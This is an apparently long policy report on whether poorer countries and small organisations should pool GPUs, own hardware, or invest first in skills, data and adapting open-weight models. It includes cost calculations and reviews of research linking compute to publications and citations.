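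Owning chips still gives a country time if the United States bans further sales, because machines already in place would keep working, while a rented service could stop overnight. A country that replaced a fifth of its chips each year would lose about a fifth of its capacity in the first year of a ban. It would fall behind its competitors much faster, because they would be buying better chips. Ownership therefore protects better against a sudden interruption than against a long dispute.

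National clusters also lose part of the saving from pooling. In the earlier example, 192 shared GPUs were enough for 20 laboratories that each needed 64 of them for 5 per cent of the time. Suppose that the laboratories are spread evenly over five countries, and that each country insists on its own cluster. The chance that no more than one of a country's four laboratories wants its GPUs at a given moment is:

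0.95⁴ + 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.81 + 0.17 ≈ 0.99

Each country can therefore manage with 64 GPUs, but the five together need 320, two-thirds more than the pool does. At Texas A&M's price, the extra 128 would cost about $7.5 million. The service would also be slightly worse, because a laboratory would find the GPUs it wanted free 86 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent in the pool. A government might reasonably pay this much to protect hospital records, but the expense would be harder to justify for research on public data.

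S&P Global notes that owners of computing hardware also have to find capital and manage more complicated operations, and may still not match the largest clouds in performance or range of services. Song and colleagues consider full self-sufficiency too expensive and too slow, and impossible for most countries. They propose that countries keep enough domestic computing for essential services such as health care and national security, and get the rest from abroad. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it.

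### Contracts and spare capacity

A customer can reduce its dependence without buying the data centre. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, recommends "managed interdependence", in which governments list what they depend on at each stage, from minerals to finished models, then find several suppliers and make portability a condition of public purchasing. For an alliance, portability could mean free export of data and software that already runs on a second company's machines. An annual trial move would show whether the alliance can switch providers in practice.

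Large alliances can more easily get such terms than a single laboratory can. Song and colleagues suggest that governments pool demand across the country to attract suppliers, and they treat interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together, as a core part of sovereignty. But a supplier that donates computing has less reason to accept conditions than one competing for a large contract, so an alliance that relies on donations may have to accept weaker protection.

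No contract would have kept Fable 5 available in June 2026, because Anthropic had to obey the US government's order whatever it had promised its customers. Using two American suppliers protects a customer if one company fails, but not from a US government decision that covers both. To guard against that, the customer needs a supplier from another country or its own hardware.

Governments need more protection for some work than for other work. The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter rules on ownership and location for more sensitive work. It would effectively keep non-European providers out of the most sensitive uses, while for ordinary uses it would mainly require data to stay in Europe. Huynh calls the tiers "a price list" because each extra degree of control costs more and may mean doing without the best technology for a time.

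Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries outside the United States and China jointly maintain a small amount of computing power as a fallback. The pool would have to be large enough for its members to leave a supplier, but would not have to match the capacity of the leading companies. Being able to leave would also make it harder for the supplier to ignore members' rules.

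A small fallback pool of 192 H100s could simultaneously run 48 copies of an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, if each copy used four chips to leave memory for users' conversations. That might keep a few essential public services going, though it could not replace commercial chatbots for a whole population. The staff would have to install the model and practise switching to it beforehand, because an order like the one in June may leave them only hours to switch.

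## The case for putting skills, data and use before hardware

Many development economists think poorer countries and small organisations should first train people, collect local data and fit existing AI tools into clinics, farms and offices, then buy chips once they have enough work to keep the hardware in use. Alliances and national data centres, by contrast, both start with acquiring chips.

The plainest reason to put skills, data and use before hardware is money. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, a Center for Global Development commentary, Grigorian (2026) argues that high public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI industrial policies. He adds that they often measure the full budget cost of these policies poorly. But he thinks they can still afford to encourage adoption by governing better and helping businesses use AI productively.

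### Who uses AI now

A person in Malawi needs a device and a connection to use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, but no Malawian GPU. A shortage of local chips therefore explains very little of the difference in its use between internet users in rich and poor countries:

| Countries | People who use the internet | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025 | Implied share of all people |
|---|---|---|---|
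| High-income | 93% | About 25% | 23% |
| Lower-middle-income | 54% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Low-income | 27% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The internet figures come from the World Bank's summary of its 2025 report and the ChatGPT figures from the World Bank's 2026 report. The last column is their product. By this rough calculation, a person in a high-income country was about 120 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country. Internet access accounts for a factor of 3.4, and the remaining factor of 36 is the difference in ChatGPT use among people who were online. Slow connections and expensive mobile data must explain some of that difference. Skills probably explain some too, since fewer than 5 per cent of people in low-income countries have basic digital skills, compared with 66 per cent in high-income ones.

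Upper-middle-income countries had a rate of 5.8 per cent. This probably makes them look further behind than they were, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, where people use Chinese chatbots instead.

Middle-income countries produced more than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025, according to the World Bank, with Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam among the top users. Low-income countries produced less than 1 per cent. Middle-income countries have nearly three-quarters of the world's population, however, and high-income countries produced about six times as much traffic per person as they did.

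Newer figures show a smaller gap. Between April and June 2026, 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the "Global North" used generative AI, compared with 16.2 per cent in the "Global South". Boechat (2026) reports these numbers in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, citing a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Microsoft's figures for 2025 put use in the North at roughly double that in the South, according to Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption rises quickly but benefits remain unequal*, so the gap may have narrowed slightly. But the 2026 figures look so much better than the table mainly because they cover all generative AI and put countries as different as Brazil and Burundi in one group.

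Businesses have also taken up AI quickly. In its 2025 report, the World Bank put deliberate adoption at 8 per cent of firms in advanced economies and lower in developing ones. Its 2026 survey found that adoption by firms in developing countries had surged to match the American rate. The survey covered 3,813 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and 392 in the United States. All were formal businesses with at least five workers, so it leaves out the market traders and family farms that provide much of the work in poor countries. Simple uses, such as asking a chatbot to draft a letter, have spread much faster than redesigning a business around AI, and the bank finds wider gaps for more complex uses and between small firms and large ones.

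### What stops people from using it

Firms that haven't adopted AI mostly cite lack of knowledge and high costs, according to the World Bank's 2026 report. Governments in developing countries cite skills and connectivity as the main obstacles for front-line services, and data for back-office work. The World Bank's October 2026 blog post *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds that weak management and institutions also hold adoption back.

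Compute doesn't top any of these lists, and some AI researchers also report that talent limits them more than compute does. But the surveys could understate the importance of compute, because a shopkeeper who pays for a chatbot doesn't see the chips behind it and would report expensive compute as a high price.

In *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a July 2026 report for the American think tank New America, Kapur and Rosenberg argue more broadly that the debate about AI pays too much attention to what the best models can do, and too little to the gap between that and what AI actually does in the world. In poorer countries, organisations adopt AI amid tight budgets, overstretched governments and fragile institutions. Kapur and Rosenberg used interviews, surveys and case studies to find out how organisations can fit AI into the way people already work. Such research is good at showing why a tool that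 worked in a demonstration goes unused in a clinic, but less good at establishing how often that happens or how much a given sum spent on training would increase use.

Governments also have to know what they are buying. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* puts public procurement in low- and middle-income countries at about 13 per cent of GDP, or $5.4 trillion a year. If a thousandth of that went to AI, it would be $5.4 billion, far more than any of the proposed compute alliances would spend in a year. Technology procurement already had a history of failed projects, inexperienced vendors and contracts that were expensive to leave. AI adds hype and products that officials don't yet know how to test. Rich countries haven't solved these problems either. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83 per cent of member countries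 have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before deployment.

The argument against buying GPUs first can also apply to buying AI first. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, and almost nine in ten of the region's ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. An AI tutor is of little use in a school without power. The World Bank accepts this and puts electricity, internet access and basic education first.

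### Small AI

The World Bank's main proposal for places without much infrastructure is "small AI", its name for affordable tools that work on everyday devices. The term covers two kinds of tool. The first uses a small model that can run on a phone or laptop and may predict just one thing, such as whether a leaf is diseased. The second, which the World Bank also recommends, reaches people through text messages or voice calls to a basic phone. Its model runs on a server elsewhere, not on the phone, and may be large.

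Text and voice services can reach people long before a data centre could. The Center for Global Development argues that discussion of the AI divide in Africa has focused on new physical infrastructure, which takes years to bring benefits, and has neglected existing text and voice lines. It suggests a fund that would start with voice services in languages with plenty of data and also pay for technology in languages with little.

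The examples are promising. In the Indian state of Telangana, an AI weather forecast helped small farmers plan for the season. Some raised their farm spending by as much as a third, and others saved up to $560 each. Kenya's judiciary uses AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which has helped reduce a large backlog. A tool in Ukraine looks for suspicious patterns in government purchasing.

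But the figures for Telangana are the top of the range, so the average farmer presumably gained less. Most projects have much weaker evidence. The World Bank found that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Developers have started thousands of pilots, and governments mostly don't know which work. Funding proper trials early would therefore be sensible, and it would help to settle how much compute the successful services need.

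### Adapting an open-weight model

Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the UN panel's November 2026 brief identifies three ways to build AI capacity: using existing systems, running or adapting openly available models, and building new ones. The panel advises countries to choose according to the problem, their resources and their priorities. It considers the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models still uncertain. But AI designed for specific tasks has already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

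Adapting an open-weight model is attractive because somebody else has already paid for the expensive initial training. The model has learned grammar, arithmetic and a great deal about the world from trillions of tokens, so a team that downloads it only has to train it on what it lacks. SEA-LION, for South-East Asian languages, and Latam-GPT, for Latin America, both build on open models.

The free models are also good. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones from January to June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The average gap was eight points on an index that combines many tests, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. A four-month delay hardly matters for advice on crops or help with a tax form.

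Small organisations are often further behind than that, because the strongest open models tend to be very large. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is 1,000 gigabytes, so holding it in memory takes at least 13 H100s. A university with four GPUs has to choose a smaller model.

The cost of adapting a smaller model follows from the same rule as before, six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a team wants to teach a new language to a model with eight billion parameters, using ten billion tokens of text:

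6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰ = 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations

At 40 per cent of full speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the job takes about 340 GPU-hours. Teaching the model a single task, such as answering farmers' questions in a set style, takes far less time. Twenty thousand examples of 500 tokens each come to ten million tokens, or 30 million over three training passes. For a job this small, the team can train an add-on rather than the whole model.

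| Job | H100s | Time | Rent at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on for one task, 8 billion parameters | 1 | 1 hour | $2 |
| Add-on for one task, 70 billion parameters | 4 | 2 hours | $18 |
| New language, 8 billion parameters | 8 | 2 days | $670 |
| New language, 70 billion parameters | 16 | 8 days | $5,900 |
| Training from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, 8 billion parameters | 256 | 12 weeks | $1 million |

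Real projects take more computing time, because short jobs use chips less efficiently and finding the right settings takes several attempts. Training a model on a new language can also weaken its earlier abilities, so developers usually mix in some text like that used in its earlier training. But even 20 attempts at the smaller language model would take only 6,800 GPU-hours. Shikoh Gitau's very low estimate of what African researchers have now, 125,000 GPU-hours a year, would cover 18 such projects.

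The examples cost much more than the computing. If a Hausa-speaking agronomist and a colleague spend a combined ten minutes writing and checking each of the 20,000 examples, the work takes about 3,300 hours. At $10 an hour, that is $33,000, while the computing bill might reach a few hundred dollars after several attempts. A free GPU cluster from the government would therefore cover only a small share of the team's costs.

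### Languages with little data

At two tokens to a word, ten billion tokens is five billion words, or 50,000 books of 100,000 words each. There is many times that much English text online, but most African languages have nothing close to it. According to the World Bank, a few languages dominate AI training data, with English far ahead.

Models learn how people use a word from many example sentences, so they make more mistakes in languages that are rare in their training data. Speakers of those languages may also pay more for the worse service. Developers choose a model's tokens, the units into which it divides text, to suit the text it will process most often, so a common English word is usually one token, while a Yoruba word may be split into several. The same question then takes more operations in Yoruba and costs more wherever a company charges by the token.

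Models perform considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French, according to Boechat's account of the UN brief. The UN Innovation Network notes that users can also get round the safeguards against dangerous answers more easily in some languages with little data. A health ministry that tests a chatbot in English could miss both problems. The panel proposes building test questions with native speakers and including dialects, which requires very little computing power but does require people who know the language.

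InkubaLM, which the World Bank lists among models built from scratch for local languages, shows how scarce training data can be. Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained the 0.4-billion-parameter model on about 2.4 billion tokens, mainly in five African languages. By the rule of thumb, one pass through that data takes an H100 about four hours. A hundred times as much compute would not have given Lelapa much more Hausa or isiXhosa text to train on.

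Somebody therefore has to create the data. African Next Voices, a project with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech on everyday matters such as farming and health, in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Speech is a good place to start, because many of these languages are spoken far more than they are written, and a voice service can help people who don't read.

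The grant works out at about $240 per hour of recorded speech. The same money would have rented 1.1 million GPU-hours, close to half of Gitau's estimate of what African researchers need in a year. But a GPU-hour can be used only once, while any number of teams can use the recordings at the same time, to train models now and in 2035. This is presumably what the UN panel means when it describes data as the layer with the highest reuse value and, at present, the scarcest investment.

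Private companies are unlikely to fill the gap by themselves, since many language communities are too small to be profitable. Governments can offer to work with companies. In September 2026, Morocco's digital ministry and the French developer Mistral AI announced two tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija. Such a deal helps other local developers more if they can access the data and the model, not only the finished tool.

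### When use needs more compute

Adapting a model is cheap, but running it for a whole country is not. Suppose that a million people each send ten requests a day to a model with 70 billion parameters, and that each request and its answer come to 500 tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, the service needs:

2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁹) = 7 × 10²⁰ operations a day

A chatbot spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, so this estimate cautiously assumes that each H100 runs at 10 per cent of full speed. At that rate, each performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a day, and the service needs 82 of them on average and perhaps 200 at busy times. Renting 82 for a year would cost $1.4 million, more than 200 times the cost of teaching the model the language. A model with eight billion parameters would need only nine or ten H100s on average, which is a good reason to use a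 small model wherever it is good enough.

Rented compute may also become harder to get. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three to four times a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. They warn that the two are difficult to compare, but a shortage on anything like that scale would raise prices, and users with the smallest budgets would have to cut back first. Some advocates of infrastructure therefore don't want to wait. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* calls on the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to treat AI infrastructure as they once treated ports and roads. Many governments can't quickly find the money and skills to upgrade their infrastructure themselves, and without outside support they can't run heavy AI workloads at all.

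Keeping a copy of an open-weight model protects its users from a sudden withdrawal like that of Fable 5, but they still depend on someone releasing the next one. The World Bank calls the present situation "a closing window" because the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. If the best developers stopped releasing their parameters, the four-month lag would grow, and countries that had planned to adapt open models would have to rely on ageing ones or go back to renting access.

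*The Infrastructure of Intelligence Is the New Development Divide*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, accepts that most countries will rent AI through the cloud, often from data centres abroad. It recommends that they finance access instead of ownership, on terms that leave them free to change course. Getting such terms takes lawyers and engineers who understand the contracts, which is another reason to spend on skills early.

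The last objection is that countries using foreign AI have little say over how it works. A ministry that only queries a foreign chatbot can report that its answers in Hausa are wrong, but it can't find out why or correct them. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, which also criticises the idea of a UN-backed AI fund, quotes the panel's warning that countries relying on foreign AI may end up "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". This problem is serious for countries that only use AI and smaller for those that adapt open-weight models, though they had no part in choosing the original training data.

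Some people in poorer countries also find advice to think small condescending. *The Global South Needs to Own Its AI Revolution*, an essay on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi, objects to the movement for "frugal AI" because it implies that local developers can't be trusted to make sustainable choices. The essay praises the spread in Africa of AI that runs on local devices, but argues that developers should be free to choose small models and that poorer countries should also pool their resources for shared infrastructure.

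Skills and compute are hard to separate for people who are still learning. Nicolás Wolovick's best students in Córdoba already have the skills, and they leave Argentina to find GPUs. A country that trained hundreds of AI engineers without giving them compute could expect to lose many of them the same way. It could prevent that by renting GPUs rather than building a data centre. Renting 500 GPU-hours a year for each of 100 students would cost about $100,000, and each student could then adapt a small model to a new language, with time left for mistakes.

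## Whether more computing power produces more and better research

The case for shared compute assumes that researchers who get more of it will do more or better research. Studies since 2020 have mostly found that researchers with more compute publish more in leading venues and are cited more often. It is much less clear how much of this success comes from the compute, because the researchers with the most GPUs also tend to have the most money, the most able colleagues and the best-known employers.

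Much of the evidence is also old by the standards of AI. Citations take years to build up, so even a study from August 2026 had to base its citation results on papers published in 2023 or earlier.

### Universities after 2012

In 2012 a program called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, by training on GPUs. Few people had expected this to work so well. The technique behind it, deep learning, soon dominated AI research and made GPUs a standard requirement. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) treated the contest as a natural experiment and asked how many papers companies and universities would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off.

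Nobody can observe that, so they estimated it with the generalised synthetic control method. Their data covered 171,394 papers at 57 leading computer science conferences from 2000 to 2019. Ten of the conferences were on AI. The other 47 were on subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing, which deep learning had affected much less. The method has four steps:

1. Find the trends that the 47 other conferences had in common.
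2. Measure how closely each AI conference followed those trends before 2012.
3. Assume that it would have gone on following them in the same way, and project its papers for each later year.
4. Subtract the projected number from the actual number.

The projection for a conference in a given year is:

projected papers = the conference's usual level + an effect for the year + an effect for the conference's size + (its sensitivity to each shared trend × that trend)

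If the projection is 30 papers from a group of universities and the conference actually had 24, the estimated effect is minus six. The averages over the AI conferences were:

| Group | Estimated effect, papers per AI conference per year | Group's average at all 57 conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | 23.2 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | 66.9 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | No clear change | 35.4 |
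| Universities ranked 101–200 | No clear change | 32.1 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | 20.0 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | 22.2 |

The paper estimates that universities ranked 301–500 published about 25 per cent fewer papers than they otherwise would have, a figure that comes from dividing 5.6 by 22.2. The percentage is shaky, because the loss of 5.6 papers is at AI conferences, while the average of 22.2 is for all 57 conferences. The same division would give universities ranked 201–300 a fall of 72 per cent, which is hard to believe. The result for universities ranked 301–500 also depends on the ranking used. When Ahmed and Wahed switched from the QS World University Rankings, used in the table, to the US News ranking, they could no longer distinguish this group's loss from zero. The loss for universities ranked 201–300 hardly changed, so it is the firmer finding.

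The method passed two checks, both on the technology companies' papers. It showed no effect at software engineering conferences, where there should have been none, or when the researchers pretended that the breakthrough had come in 2009. Large companies and famous universities gained from a change in AI research after 2012.

Showing that compute was the cause is harder. Deep learning increased the demand for GPUs, large private datasets and people who could train neural networks at the same time. Ahmed and Wahed tried to isolate the effect of compute by comparing publication counts with OpenAI's estimate of how many operations the best-known models used each year. As that number rose, companies published more papers and universities ranked below 100 published fewer. But the estimate gives only one number per year, and anything else that rose steadily after 2012, such as pay for AI specialists,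 would correlate with publication counts in much the same way.

The wording of the papers is slightly more informative. Lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods, such as support vector machines, and about the cost of computation. Researchers short of GPUs would be expected to write such papers, but a department that had lost its deep-learning specialists might have written them too. The study's data end in 2019, before GPT-3 and the chatbots that followed, so it is best read as an account of that earlier period.

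### Topics that need more compute

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications on the 25 largest topics in machine learning. When these words became 10 per cent more common in a topic between 2012 and 2021, the share of its papers from purely academic teams typically fell by 1.7 per cent. In natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, the fall was 2.4 per cent.

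Counting words is a crude way to measure compute, since "large-scale" may describe a dataset. The share of purely academic teams also falls when academics add co-authors from companies, so it could have fallen even if academics were as active in these topics as before.

The same paper reports a much steeper fall among notable models. Academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of those in the top quarter for training compute when released in the early 2010s, and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. This is good evidence of who could afford large training runs, but weaker evidence that compute improves research, because the researchers picked the models for their heavy use of compute.

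Shared machines helped some academics stay in the field. ProtT5-XXL, a model trained on protein sequences, was the largest in its class from an academically led team. Its developers trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory, but with less than 1 per cent of the compute used for industry's largest model.

Many other academics turned to models that companies had already trained. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that anyone could download. At NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, the number of papers that used or studied BERT and related models rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Besiroglu and colleagues see a risk that companies will set the direction of academic research through the models they choose to release. But BERT also let people without a computing cluster do useful work on a large model, as newer open-weight models do now.

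### What researchers said in 2022

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, asked American AI researchers what limited their work. They received 533 replies, mostly in June 2022, of which 123 were incomplete. Ninety per cent of respondents rated talent or specialised knowledge as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. Fifty-two per cent said they would first hire someone if their budget doubled, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute.

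Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or staff than for lack of compute. Lack of compute seems to have changed projects more often than it stopped them. Some 43 per cent had never rejected a project for that reason in the previous two years, but 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised one.

Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers about how much they worried and how many GPU-hours their most demanding project had used. Similar GPU-hours do not necessarily mean similar computing power, because an hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

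The survey has two biases that probably make compute look less important. Its list of about 31,000 people was made up of authors at leading AI venues and people in AI jobs, so anyone who had left the field for lack of GPUs was unlikely to be on it. The survey also ended in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents who already used a lot of compute were the most worried about getting enough, especially if they were academics. Work on large models has since become far more common, so overall worry has probably risen.

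Talent may still matter most. Respondents could choose several kinds of government help, and 325 chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. A grant can pay for any of the other three, so the preference for grants doesn't show that respondents had little use for GPUs. It does suggest that a programme should ask applicants what they lack before giving them all the same thing.

### GPUs and citations

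Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Papers about them rose from 2 per cent of accepted papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2024, according to Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They examined 5,889 such papers from eight conferences and surveyed 229 authors. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few papers used far more.

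Papers whose authors used more GPUs were cited somewhat more often. The link was stronger when the researchers measured total processing speed, which gives newer chips more weight. But only about 16 per cent of papers gave the number of GPUs, and those figures were often wrong. The researchers compared the published figure with the author's own answer for 140 papers. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46 per cent of cases and fewer in 15 per cent. Some authors explained that they had left experiments out of the final version.

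Hao and colleagues also conclude that more compute makes acceptance at a top conference more likely. Their evidence is thin. Only one of the eight conferences, ICLR, publishes its rejected papers. Accepted papers there used more GPUs on average than rejected ones, but the range of GPU use in the two groups overlapped almost completely.

Even a strong link between GPUs and citations could arise without GPUs having any effect, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that papers from famous universities always get 60 citations and papers from other universities always get 20, however many GPUs they use. Suppose also that famous universities own more GPUs:

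| | Many GPUs | Few GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Famous universities | 80 papers, 60 citations each | 20 papers, 60 citations each |
| Other universities | 20 papers, 20 citations each | 80 papers, 20 citations each |
| Average citations | 52 | 28 |

Papers that use many GPUs could have nearly twice as many citations even if giving their researchers more GPUs would have no effect. Real universities differ in many ways that could produce such a gap. For example, a well-known laboratory attracts better students, has more contacts who read its work and finds it easier to raise money for a cluster. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that resources, reputation and networks probably influence their results.

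Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) went further in separating these influences in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. For each paper that gave enough detail, they estimated computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs in its largest set-up by the chip's peak speed. They then compared citations among papers on the same topic from the same year, adjusting for the conference, team size and number of organisations involved.

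Papers with ten times the GPU capability ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. At that rate, a paper at the 50th percentile would move to between the 53rd and 54th if it used 40 GPUs instead of four of the same kind. At $2 per GPU-hour, the extra 36 GPUs would cost about $52,000 a month. The effect may be smaller, because a second way of ranking citations gave a difference of 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

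To account for reputation, Chen and colleagues also controlled for the authors' earlier citations, their experience and the standing of their institutions. This reduced the estimated link by only about an eighth. Such records don't cover everything that makes a laboratory successful, however, and the researchers do not present the remaining link as cause and effect.

The averages may also hide a larger benefit for a few papers. In a model of raw citation counts, which gives more weight to the most cited papers, ten times the GPU capability was associated with 61 per cent more citations. Of the papers in the top fifth for GPU capability, 14.5 per cent were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1 per cent of the rest. Compute may therefore do more to produce an occasional highly cited paper than to improve the typical one.

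That top fifth had between 84 and 90 per cent of the GPU capability but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. The other four-fifths of papers received about 16 times as many citations for each unit of capability. This suggests that compute has diminishing returns, in which case moving some of it to less well-equipped researchers would raise total output. But many papers in the other four-fifths would have earned most of their citations with hardly any GPUs, so the ratio greatly overstates how many citations more compute would add.

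Comparing papers on the same topic also has a drawback, because one of the main things compute can do for researchers is let them change topics. Someone who gets a cluster may move from analysing grammar to training language models, where papers attract far more attention. Chen and colleagues compare that person's new papers only with others on language models, so their estimate leaves out the attention gained by moving. It is more useful for predicting what happens when researchers get more GPUs for the work they already do.

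The two studies have conflicting findings about which hardware matters. Hao and colleagues found a stronger link with processing speed than with the number of GPUs, while Chen and colleagues found that the number of GPUs was more consistently linked to citations and awards than newer chips were. Their samples differ, and neither team could reliably measure total use for most papers, so eight GPUs that ran for an afternoon count the same as eight that ran for three months.

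### Supercomputers in other sciences

The link looks stronger across science as a whole. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, searched papers in 27 fields for AI-related terms and for acknowledgements of a supercomputer or similar machine. They measured novelty by whether a paper introduced a term that later papers took up. After allowing for differences such as the authors' institutions and earlier citations, they estimated the chance of introducing such a term at about 5 per cent for papers that used neither AI nor a supercomputer, 7 to 8 per cent for those that used one, and 16 per cent for those that used both.

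The threefold difference is large, but supercomputer users are an unusual group. Many get computing time only after a committee has judged their project promising, and some of those projects would have produced new ideas on a smaller machine. Bianchini and colleagues suggest that abler researchers and elite institutions may also adopt new tools earlier. Novel terms are also more common in a young field, where much has yet to be named.

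Their figures also show that only about 1 per cent of AI papers in 2024 acknowledged using such a machine. The true share is higher, because the search missed roughly a third of the papers that had used one, and because company clusters rarely appear in acknowledgements. Less powerful equipment is evidently enough for the questions that most published AI research addresses.

### Smaller and older models

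Many scientists use AI models without building them, and they tend to use old ones. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,629 foundation models through more than half a million papers that cited them. The models scientists used were three to six years old on average, depending on the field. In 2015 the average model in scientific use was 5.4 times larger than the average new model, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one in use.

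Expense may explain part of this lag, but researchers could have good reasons for much of it. Vision models account for 62 per cent of the uses, and a biologist counting cells in microscope images has little need for a language model with a hundred billion parameters. Switching models mid-project also makes old and new results harder to compare. Publication delays make the models look older than they were when researchers chose them.

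Papers that used larger models had more citations, about 1.2 times as many for each tenfold increase in parameters, after allowing for year and field. Trišović and colleagues call this suggestive. Better-funded groups can more easily run large models, so funding may explain this link, as it may explain the link between GPUs and citations. The data end in 2024. Scientists' use of closed models, many of them very large, grew more than fivefold a year until 2023. These models run on the developer's chips, so scientists may since have moved to larger models without getting more GPUs of their own.

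### Working with companies

Academics could also get compute by working with people who have it. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) measured how often they do in about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. They compared the share of papers with both academic and industry authors to the share expected if authors formed teams at random.

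Suppose that three-quarters of all authors are academics and the rest work in industry. A random team of five would include both kinds unless all five came from the same side:

1 − (0.75⁵ + 0.25⁵) ≈ 0.76

If 20 per cent of papers actually have both, the index is 0.20 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.26. In the study, the index was mostly between 0.23 and 0.37. Correcting for papers with unknown affiliations raised it to between 0.33 and 0.47, still less than half the level expected by chance.

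Maganur and Kejriwal suggest the compute gap as a likely cause, but they did not measure compute. People mostly write papers with nearby colleagues, so any field would probably score well below one. The index also shows no clear trend over five years in which industry's computing power grew enormously. If a shortage of compute were the main barrier to collaboration between the two sides, we would expect the index to have changed.

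Joint papers by companies and universities remain the exception, and the partnerships that do form favour universities that are already strong. According to Ahmed and Wahed, the rise of deep learning led companies to publish about 26 extra papers per AI conference per year with the top 50 universities, but only four with those ranked 301–500. An alliance that relies on companies to choose their academic partners is likely to favour strong universities too.

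### Expertise as a rival explanation

Countries also build on what their researchers already know. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted nearly 500,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. They treated two topics as close if the same people tended to publish on both. A country counted as specialised in a topic if the topic made up a larger share of its papers than of the world's. Japan was strong in robotics, for example, and China in computer vision. From one decade to the next, countries were more likely to gain specialities close to those they already had.

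This fits the view that skills matter more than machines, since a new cluster would do little for language research in a country with no language researchers. But Zhou and colleagues did not measure compute either, and expertise and equipment often grow together. A country with a strong vision group has probably been buying GPUs for it for years. Their finding is more useful for deciding where to put new compute, which will probably achieve most near a group that already knows how to use it.

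### Questions that fit the machine

Researchers choose questions that their equipment can answer, which may be one reason for Shikoh Gitau's low estimate of Africa's research needs. Someone who plans an experiment for four GPUs and finishes it may truthfully report that compute did not hold the project back. One respondent told Gelles and colleagues, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". That person would have liked more compute, but would be counted in most statistics as not needing it.

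This selection problem affects nearly all the evidence on demand. The median foundation-model paper used four GPUs, about as many as the typical academic in Khandelwal's survey had. Researchers may use four because that is enough, or because they have no more. Usage figures alone don't show which explanation is right, and the two would justify opposite policies.

The effects of a shortage of computing power build up over a career. A student in a department without a cluster learns methods that don't require one, looks for problems that suit those methods, and later teaches the methods to others. After ten years, the department may genuinely prefer another statistician to GPUs, partly because of the shortage.

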